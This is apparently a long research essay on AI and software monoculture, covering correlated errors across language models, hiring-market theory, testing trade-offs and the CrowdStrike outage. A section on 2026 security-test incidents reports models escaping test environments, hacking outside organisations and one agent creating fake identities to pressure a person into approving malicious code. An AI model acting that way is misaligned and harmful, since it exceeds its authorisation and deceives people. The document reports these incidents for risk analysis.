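
*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists, applied the farming analogy to Microsoft. It cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States, and another that its market share exceeded 97%. Because nearly all computers had the same weaknesses, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could use the same attack on almost every computer it reached. Adding more computers of the same kind would not prevent this. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers installed in government or in any critical industry.

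A market split 94 to 6 has an effective number of about 1.1 operating systems by the sum-of-squares measure used earlier for lineages, and the proposed cap would raise that to at least two. The sceptics thought this was too little to matter. Bradner (2004) accepted that monocultures were dangerous but saw no prospect of more than about three usable operating systems. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a company with two systems has to watch for weaknesses in both.

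Bruce Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report, came to agree with much of this. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argues that South America's potatoes are protected by having hundreds of varieties, and that two is little better than one. Expertise is also limited, so one system locked down by experts can be safer than two configured by less skilled staff. And computers with the same operating system differ more than cloned potatoes do, because they have different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. This is why the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of the more than a billion machines it could in principle have attacked.

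Schneier is right that two systems give much less protection than hundreds, but whether two are better than one depends on how much society can bear to lose. If hospitals can cope when half of their computers fail but not when all of them do, a second operating system makes a great difference. The remark about firewalls also applies to AI, because organisations that use the same model may give it different permissions and outside checks. These could contain a failure, even though different prompts do little to prevent one.

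A cap on market share is harder to apply to AI than to operating systems. Windows and its rivals share little code, so an attack on a flaw in one usually doesn't harm the others. AI models with different names may be closely related, so a regulator could enforce the 50% limit by brand and still leave most users exposed to the same flaw.

The US Air Force faced the question in practice when it decided to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop on the plan in October 2007. The resulting report, by Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three kinds:

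- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a computer. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everyone.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because one error exposes every machine.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and use the trust that others place in it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can pick whichever machine has the easiest weakness.

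The workshop participants believed that configuration mistakes were the main problem at the time, though they had no data to confirm this. They advised the Air Force to adopt the uniform system but add automatic randomisation of the software's internal layout, which would make technology attacks less reliable. They warned that this would often turn a break-in into a crash, which would still leave someone in combat without a working computer. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) also concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence. They expected attackers to adapt, so the best mixture would change as defenders closed off the easier attacks.

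AI agents face versions of all three. An agent permitted to make payments it doesn't need to make is badly configured, and one approved set-up could fix that for everyone. A sentence that reliably makes a model ignore its instructions works against every copy of the model, so variety helps. Trust attacks become a danger when agents act on one another's messages. Suppose each agent design has a 10% chance of containing a weakness that an attacker can find, and that controlling one agent is enough to mislead the rest. The attacker then has a 10% chance of succeeding against a network with one design and a 41% chance against a network with five independent designs, even though the chance that all five have such a weakness is only one in 100,000.

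## How alike the failures of present AI systems are

The last example assumed that five agent designs had independent weaknesses. The weaknesses of AI models now in use are far from independent, and even models from rival companies often fail on the same questions. A rule that put everyone on one model would therefore lose less than in the example, because it would give up only the independence that existing lineages have. Researchers estimate that independence by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

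### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models, mostly using two public collections of multiple-choice results. One collection, from Stanford's HELM project, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. The other collection, from Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

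The 60% does not measure how often two models are wrong together, so it is not the failure correlation ρ. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and ρ is 0, even if they choose the same wrong option every time. If they always miss the same questions, ρ is 1, even if they pick wrong options at random and match only a third of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, so its measure reflects both how often they fail together and how often their wrong answers match.

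Agreement on wrong answers matters most when AI systems vote or check one another, because a shared mistake looks like confirmation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong agreed so often that they outvoted those that were right.

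Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to twenty firms rank the same applicants and each interviews its top quarter. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But that figure doesn't measure error, because twenty perfect judges would all choose the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%.

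### Failing on the same questions

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured ρ directly. Fifteen models from nine developers answered a mixed set of mostly easy questions and a harder set. The average ρ between two models was 0.46 on the mixed set and 0.38 on the harder set. By the formula for the effective number of systems, a thousand models with a ρ of 0.46 would be equivalent to only about two independent ones when they all answer the same question.

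Chen also counted the questions that every model got wrong, using larger groups of models.

| Test | Average ρ | Best single model wrong | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 67 models, 330 questions | 0.53 | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| Programming, 18 models, 63 problems | 0.27 | 17.5% | 7.9% |
| Science, multiple choice, 52 models, 130 questions | 0.25 | 15.4% | 0% |

The last two columns show roughly how much uniformity increases shared failure. If every organisation used the best model for mathematics and it always gave the same answers, all of them would fail together on 16.4% of questions, compared with 5.2% if they were spread across all 67 models. The comparison doesn't hold reliability equal, since users of the weaker models would fail more often individually.

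The table also shows that ρ is a poor guide to how often every model fails on the same question. Its average was lower in programming than in mathematics, but the share of questions that no model solved was higher. This comparison is rough, because the two tests used different groups of models and there were only five programming problems that no model solved. But Chen also proves that, with three or more models, correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all of them fail. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation in the mathematics test predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of questions, less than half the actual figure.

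Chen's explanation is that every model fails on the same few questions, much as a common cause disables every unit in the beta-factor model. If these make up 5% of questions and models err independently on 20% of the rest, two models both fail on 8.8% of all questions and five all fail on 5.03%. Adding more models can't reduce the rate at which all of them fail below 5%.

Some of those questions may be faulty. A mistake in the answer key makes every correct model appear to fail. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an audit that flagged 5.5% of questions as possible errors of this kind. That study used a different test, and removing the flagged questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%. But a similar rate in Chen's mathematics test would be enough to account for all seventeen questions that every model missed.

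The format of a test also affects how often all models fail the same question. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, so that models had to write their own answers, every model failed on ten of them. With the options, at least one model had answered each question correctly. Guessing probably explains much of the difference, since at least one of dozens of models is likely to pick the right option by chance. Organisations mostly give AI systems work without answer options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every available system would fail.

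### More capable models make more similar mistakes

In Kim and colleagues' HELM data, more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was 13.5 percentage points higher, other things being equal. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. In the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy added 5.0 points and having the same developer added 6.6.

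Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance, both would be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%. If they agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. κ is 0 when models agree as often as chance predicts and negative when they agree less often. CAPA can use the probability a model assigns to each option, so two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between the same two options don't count as disagreeing completely.

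Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models had higher κ. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem enough to avoid it.

The correlation between models' errors (ρ) can rise without the models failing together more often. Suppose two models each miss 20% of questions, including 5% that both miss, so ρ is about 0.06. Later versions correct half of the mistakes that only one model made and none of the shared ones. Each model now misses 12.5% of questions and ρ is 0.31, but they still fail together on 5%. Some evidence suggests that progress takes this form. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a study of several AI systems serving the same people. When one system became more accurate,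 the benefit went to people whom the other systems already classified correctly.

Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model supervises another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether the free-text answers of 39 models were right. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, whether or not the models were related, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. An organisation that has one company's model check another company's may therefore miss many errors.

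### Traders and forecasters

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for shared behaviour outside ordinary question-answering by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. Good traders should agree on how to respond to a gap between an asset's price and its true value, so they removed that part of each trade and correlated the remainder across the 21 possible pairs of models. The remainder was more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models, but pairs from the same company were not detectably more alike than others. Averaging over more models could not reduce the variance of this remainder below about half that of a single model. These results are tentative because the 21 pairs come from only seven models.

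Ross and colleagues also simulated whole markets, each containing copies of one model alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Replacing random traders with copies of the model kept prices closer to the asset's true value. The effect reversed when every copy received the same eight false comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of one model, pricing errors then reached five to seven times the baseline. Because each market contained only one model, the simulation didn't test whether mixing models would have been safer. But all three models tested were misled by the comments, so mixing those three would probably have helped little.

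*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts this correlation with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

This overstates the models' shared bias, because the error in each forecast is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). Two forecasters who say 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, since their errors depend only on the outcomes. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

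Spiro then asked whether the models' errors had spread to people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 179 of the questions were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's combined forecasts later moved towards what the models would predict, but movement towards the true outcome explained the change, and the remaining effect of the models was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, so the result doesn't rule out some influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and they had little reason to copy the three models because their own forecasts were much better. Less experienced people might rely on AI much more.

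### Hard questions or shared flaws

Models may fail together because they share a flaw or because some questions are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee described the second effect in programs written by isolated teams. Suppose every model gets the easy half of a test right and has an independent 60% chance of getting each question in the hard half right. Each model is then right on 80% of questions overall, and the correlation between any two models' failures, ρ, is 0.25 even though the models share no flaw.

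Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any estimate of monoculture depends on how one expects independent models to behave. The baselines used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues don't allow for some questions being harder than others. Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and, for each question, a difficulty term d and a sensitivity to ability, a. The chance of a right answer then depends on aθ + d. They then correlated what these predictions left unexplained.

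That remaining correlation would be zero in the example of easy and hard questions. In the HELM and Hugging Face data, it was much smaller than the earlier estimates, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The adjustment can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model has learned the same false fact, questions about that fact will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. Correlations among them appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of the supposedly hard questions right. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of questions and models can explain away any pattern of shared failure. Researchers therefore have to decide on other grounds which differences between questions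 an adjustment should remove.

Jo and colleagues draw a different conclusion for each collection. The HELM models may be too similar for the data to show whether they form a monoculture. The Hugging Face models fall into two clusters that match their developers and model families more closely than their skills, which they take as evidence of some monoculture.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper from August, also finds that difficulty explains most of the overlap. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between models was −0.018. CAPA and correlation are different measures, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how much the overlap fell. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. In a second test, ten models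 answered 1,500 new questions, and a small positive dependence between developers' models (0.068) remained after the adjustment.

Simultaneous failures can do damage even if the correlation between them disappears after adjusting for question difficulty. If a thousand organisations each use an independent model like those in the example, none fail on an easy question, but about 400 fail at once on a hard one. Their customers are harmed as much as if a shared flaw had caused the failures. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If a task is hard for every model of the present kind, organisations need to give it to people or add some other kind of check, but if the models fail because they share a base or data, a model built differently might succeed.

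A shared input can also make otherwise independent models fail together, as the false comments did in Ross and colleagues' markets. In one of Zinner's experiments, a severe conflict between instructions made joint failure 4.3 times as common. Tests that use ordinary questions don't measure this danger.

### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers reported similar failures. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained access to the systems of three organisations. On 6 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*).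 The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed a similar case involving Gemini.

The developers trained these models separately, but many of the tests had a common source. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that the testing firm Irregular was behind tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real systems. A spokesperson called the incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four tests in which its models had reached the internet. One outside partner had built all four, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

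A shared mistake in the test set-up therefore explains how models from at least some of these companies reached real systems. Using a different model would not have closed the connection. Irregular's statement came before Google's disclosure, so it doesn't show that Google's case had the same cause. The timing of the reports is also weak evidence that the models failed together, because Anthropic had urged other laboratories to review their own tests.

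The test set-up can't explain everything the models did. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI still took unauthorised actions. According to Ortutay, one agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the Institute's testing from the misconfigured tests, though Anthropic's model ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards in both.

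To measure how far different developers' models share a tendency to act without authorisation, researchers would have to run them all in the same scenarios and count how often each one held back. Disclosures of break-ins alone can't provide a value for ρ.

### What separate vendors, bases and training data provide

Buying from a different vendor reduces correlation only slightly. The table compares values of ρ from Chen's tests, and its last column gives the largest effective number of systems possible at each value, however many models an organisation adds.

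| Comparison | ρ | Largest effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy questions, models from one developer | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Mostly easy questions, models from different developers | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Harder questions, models from one developer | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Harder questions, models from different developers | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Repeated answers from one model | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| Different models of similar accuracy | 0.42 | 2.4 |

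Using several different models instead of copies of one helps much more than choosing those models from different companies. Even so, the gain in accuracy was modest. When Chen combined three answers, those from three different models of similar accuracy beat three from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When the models differed widely in quality, a majority vote of three usually did worse than the best model alone.

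Other evidence suggests that vendor names are a poor guide to which models fail together. Zinner found almost no match between developers and the groups of models that tended to fail together. In the study of fifteen small models, average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 by the more robust measures, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some likely reasons: vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base models and test their products on the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring ρ directly, and again after every update. Using separate vendors does protect against events that affect one company, such as an outage or a faulty update, but these tests don't cover such events.

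Using models with different bases probably matters more than using different vendors, because two models with the same base can be nearly interchangeable. In Kim and colleagues' data, when a Llama model that can process images and an earlier text-only Llama model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Their names made the relationship fairly obvious, but a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Across the Hugging Face collection, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to agreement.

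Separate bases lose some of their value if developers then distil from the same teacher. In a controlled experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained twenty small handwritten-digit classifiers on labels from one teacher. Afterwards, far fewer distinct attacks were needed to defeat most of the group, although each network was about as easy to fool as before. Testing each network separately would not have revealed this change. Separate bases do weaken the hidden transfer of traits through generated text, which was strongest between models with the same starting point.

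The value of separate training data is the hardest to estimate, because the leading developers all draw heavily on the public internet. In another experiment with digit-reading networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared three groups. Networks in the first group differed only in their starting parameters. Those in the second also differed in how they were trained and which examples they saw, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. Defeating most of the third group took substantially more attacks than defeating most of either other group. But all the networks learned from one collection of digits, so none had truly separate data.

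Spiro's results suggest that models may learn human errors from public text. Before ChatGPT launched, human forecasters and the three models were most biased on much the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. The comparison covers only five broad topics, however, and the resemblance disappeared after the launch. If models do learn their errors this way, companies that train on the same public text will reproduce many of the same mistakes, even if they share no code or parameters.

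## What uniformity gains in accuracy, inspection and repair

Organisations often have good reasons to use the same AI system. Its developer can spread the cost of building it over many customers, and if it is more accurate than the alternatives, each customer gains by switching to it. But the customers as a group can lose, even if nothing goes badly wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use a model of hiring to show how.

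In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Neither firm knows how good the candidates are, so each relies on a ranking from either its own recruiter or a vendor's algorithm. The two recruiters make mistakes independently of each other. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking if they both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

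Suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking φ times less likely. Let φ be 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows a firm's average gain in thousands of dollars.

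| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then gains slightly less than if both had kept their recruiters. The algorithm ranks the best candidate last 12.4% of the time, and both firms then miss that person. Two recruiters both miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time, because one often catches the other's mistake.

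Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever rankings meet two conditions. One is a preference for the first position:

E(π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁) > 0

Here π and σ are independent rankings of equal accuracy, and π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second candidates in π. The condition means that when two rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

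The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a recruiter. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm would do better with its own recruiter. If the algorithm were almost perfect, the firm would do better with the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, it does worse at that point than if both firms used recruiters. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, both firms have a reason to adopt it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

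In the example, this happens only if the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, both firms do better by sharing the algorithm than by using their recruiters. Other kinds of ranking error can remove the effect. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be picked next. Under this model, firms do equally well whether they share a ranking or use independent, equally accurate ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with fifteen candidates in which a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

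The losses also seem modest. The loss was about 4% in one of their examples, which had three candidates. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that when firms choose their own sources of advice and no candidate has negative value, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. If it were less than half, much of the value would still be available, and some firm could gain by changing its source of advice.

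This guarantee assumes that firms can change their source of advice, which a rule requiring everyone to use one approved model would prevent. It also assumes that every source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. A shared flaw can violate that assumption by making a model consistently wrong about certain cases, and the guarantee weakens as this bias grows.

### The same people rejected everywhere

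A shared algorithm can also harm the people it judges. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenization" for when some people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two firms each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, we would expect both to reject the same 4% by chance. If both actually reject the same 10%, the measure is 2.5.

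Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components increase this number. Using German credit records and US census data, they trained small models to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records from the same dataset. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

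Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. In one experiment, models classified celebrity photographs by whether the person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch on those photographs shared more failures than models that were all adapted from CLIP, a large image model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of a narrow dataset, which CLIP's much broader training helped the adapted models avoid. Models with a common base may therefore share fewer failures than models trained separately on the same narrow data. Among the adapted models, those that left CLIP unchanged shared more failures than those that fine-tuned it.

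Some groups may be more exposed to shared errors than others. Stanford HAI describes a follow-up study that compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models were right together or wrong together more often than chance would predict for darker skin, and slightly less often than chance would predict for lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference.

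Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture in hiring need not exclude more people. (Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 paper.) If a hundred people apply for ninety jobs and firms fill every job, ten people are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another using the same algorithm, because the first firm's runner-up may be the next firm's top remaining candidate.

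Any one person's risk of exclusion can also be the same whether firms share an algorithm or use separate ones. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and we know nothing about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. With a shared algorithm, a given candidate comes last, and so isn't hired, in two of the six possible rankings. With separate algorithms, the candidate isn't hired in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also a one in three chance.

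The argument depends on there being a fixed number of places, each open to only one person. Bommasani and colleagues had already accepted that some people must be rejected everywhere if there are more candidates than jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm could exclude more people where there is no such limit, as with film awards, since every jury can honour the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

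Safety failures are more like the awards than the jobs, because the number of failures isn't fixed. As in the hiring example, sharing one system can leave each agent's own risk unchanged. But in that example exactly one candidate always misses out, whereas two agents may both fail or both succeed. Hedden and Raghavan's reply therefore shows that uniformity needn't increase the average number of failures, but it doesn't answer the safety objection, which is that agents sharing a system may fail together.

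They also argue that a single algorithm can match a diverse set by combining its members' judgments. In their simulations, each firm had its own noisy estimate of the value of each of 1,000 candidates. Firms chose the best people when they all used an algorithm that averaged these estimates. They did almost as well using their separate estimates, and noticeably worse when they all shared just one of them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining estimates would always be practical, because someone would have to pay for every source of information.

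Combining models reduces how often failures happen but not how many systems each failure affects. Suppose five models err independently on 10% of inputs. A majority vote of the five errs on about 0.9%. If a thousand organisations all use the vote and receive the same inputs, they all fail together on that 0.9%. If 200 organisations use each model instead, an average of 100 organisations fail on each input, but all thousand fail together on only one input in 100,000.

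The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. If everyone can see everyone else's results and picks whichever option has done best so far, a few unlucky early results can make them all abandon the better option. Separate groups that don't share results are less likely to all make this mistake, and in the simulations society identified the better of two options more often with more groups. Deliberate experiments can reduce the problem. Without them, a regulator who approves one model for everyone will have to choose its successor with little evidence about how the alternatives would have performed.

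### Testing one model or twenty

Another argument for uniformity is that testers have limited time. Suppose they can run 200,000 test jobs, and each model has one flaw of its own that appears once in 100,000 jobs. If the testers divide the jobs equally among twenty models, each model gets 10,000, and they miss its flaw 90.5% of the time. If they spend all the jobs on one model, they miss its flaw only 13.5% of the time.

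Suppose also that developers correct every flaw the testers find. Each year, there is a 1% chance that some event triggers a model's remaining flaw for all its users at once. The thousand organisations either divide equally among the twenty models or all use the same one.

| | Average failures a year | Average damage if it grows with the square of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty models, 10,000 tests each | 9.0 | 530 |
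| One model, 200,000 tests | 1.4 | 1,353 |

If damage is proportional to the number of failures, concentrated testing makes the single model almost seven times safer. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the single model does about two and a half times as much damage on average, because each of its rarer failures affects a thousand organisations instead of fifty. With 300,000 test jobs, the two arrangements do about equal damage by the squared measure, and with more, the single model does less damage by both measures.

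The example assumes that deeper testing predictably improves reliability, which engineers have disputed. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality, combined by majority vote, would be more reliable than one excellent program that took the same effort. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha concluded in 2001 that one reliable program is almost always the better use of a limited budget.

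Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked Hatton's reasoning against two earlier experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, they imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs. The benefit of voting fluctuated but tended to grow as the remaining programs became more reliable, as Hatton expected. The other experiment, with twenty programs and simulated sensor failures, showed the opposite trend. Voting cut failures by a factor of 64 where single programs failed on about 6,400 inputs in a million, but only by half where they failed on 38 in a million. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that neither using several versions nor building one good version is always better.

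Testers could do more testing on the same budget by using one set of tests for all twenty models. But Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that some kinds of testing make programs more reliable but less diverse. Their example is back-to-back testing, in which testers run several programs on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. This removes mistakes that only one program makes but misses those that all of them make. AI developers who all correct their models against the same benchmarks may have a similar problem, because the remaining failures will tend to be ones that the benchmarks don't cover.

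Uniformity also helps after testing ends. If each of the thousand organisations gives its agent a hundred jobs a day and all the agents use one model, a flaw that appears once in 100,000 jobs will show up about once a day. If the organisations are split evenly among twenty models, each with its own equally rare flaw, each flaw will show up about once every twenty days. The developer of the single model can also send one correction to everyone, whereas twenty developers have to find and fix twenty flaws. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about discrimination, which may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines every outcome.

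### The CrowdStrike outage

The channel that delivers a correction to everyone can also deliver a fault. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed Windows computers. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. The outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

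Those devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the wide effects to CrowdStrike's popularity among companies that run critical services. A regulator who looked only at CrowdStrike's share of all Windows computers would not have found a monoculture.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new kind of detection rule that was defined with 21 inputs, although the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The twelve fixed cases in the automated tests and the first rules sent to customers all accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value for that input, and computers crashed trying to read an input that didn't exist.

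Each extra test job in the example of the twenty models has some chance of revealing the flaw, but CrowdStrike's twelve test cases would not have triggered the crash however many times the company ran them. A separate program that checked new rules before release missed the problem because it, too, assumed that the software would supply 21 inputs. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the new rules partly because it trusted that checker and partly because the original test and four earlier releases had gone well.

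Some customers deliberately kept some of their computers one or two versions behind the latest release of the main software, but this variation gave them little protection. The detection rules arrived separately, and customers could not delay them. The faulty update went to every Windows computer that was online and running a version of the main software released since February. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, so an organisation that also used those systems would have kept some of its machines working.

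CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which shows how fast a central correction can be. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the faulty file, but many that had already crashed needed repair by hand, which GeekWire describes as starting each machine in safe mode and deleting the file. According to CrowdStrike, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online ten days after the outage. The company has since begun to release such updates in stages.

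If an AI model runs on its developer's own servers, a faulty update would probably be easier to reverse, because the developer could restore the previous version without touching customers' computers. But that would not undo any harm the agents had already done, such as paying fraudulent invoices or deleting records.

### Withdrawing the only model

An organisation whose AI model develops a serious fault can return to an earlier version, switch to another model or do without one until a repair is ready. An earlier version helps only if it lacks the fault or does not trigger it. CrowdStrike's older rules were safe to restore, even though the main software had contained the error since February, because those rules never used the missing input. If a criminal found a way to exploit a flaw in an AI model, returning to an earlier version with the same flaw would not help.

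If no other model is available, everyone may keep using a faulty one because stopping would cost more. Suppose the flaw costs each organisation an average of $1,000 a day, going without an AI system costs $10,000 a day, and a repair takes thirty days. Using the faulty model until it is repaired then costs $30,000. An organisation that can switch to a tested substitute after one day without an AI system loses only $10,000, so it switches. Without a substitute, stopping until the repair is done costs $300,000, so the organisation keeps the faulty model running.

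In this example, an organisation with a substitute should switch if the flaw costs more than about $333 a day, but one without should stop only if the flaw costs more than $10,000 a day. A regulator who had approved only one model would therefore have reason to tolerate flaws up to thirty times as costly.

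## Which disasters diversity prevents and which it invites

A second AI lineage gives people something to switch to when the first one fails, but it may have a dangerous flaw of its own. Whether adding lineages makes a disaster less likely depends on how many of them must be flawed to cause it. Suppose each lineage has an independent 10% chance of being dangerously flawed. With one lineage, the chance of disaster is 10%. The table gives the chance with four, and the last column shows how reliable each lineage must be for four to be safer than one.

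| Flawed lineages a disaster takes | Chance of disaster with four lineages | Four are safer if each lineage's chance of a flaw is below |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 34% | (never safer) |
| At least two | 5.2% | 23% |
| At least three | 0.37% | 77% |
| All four | 0.01% | 100% |

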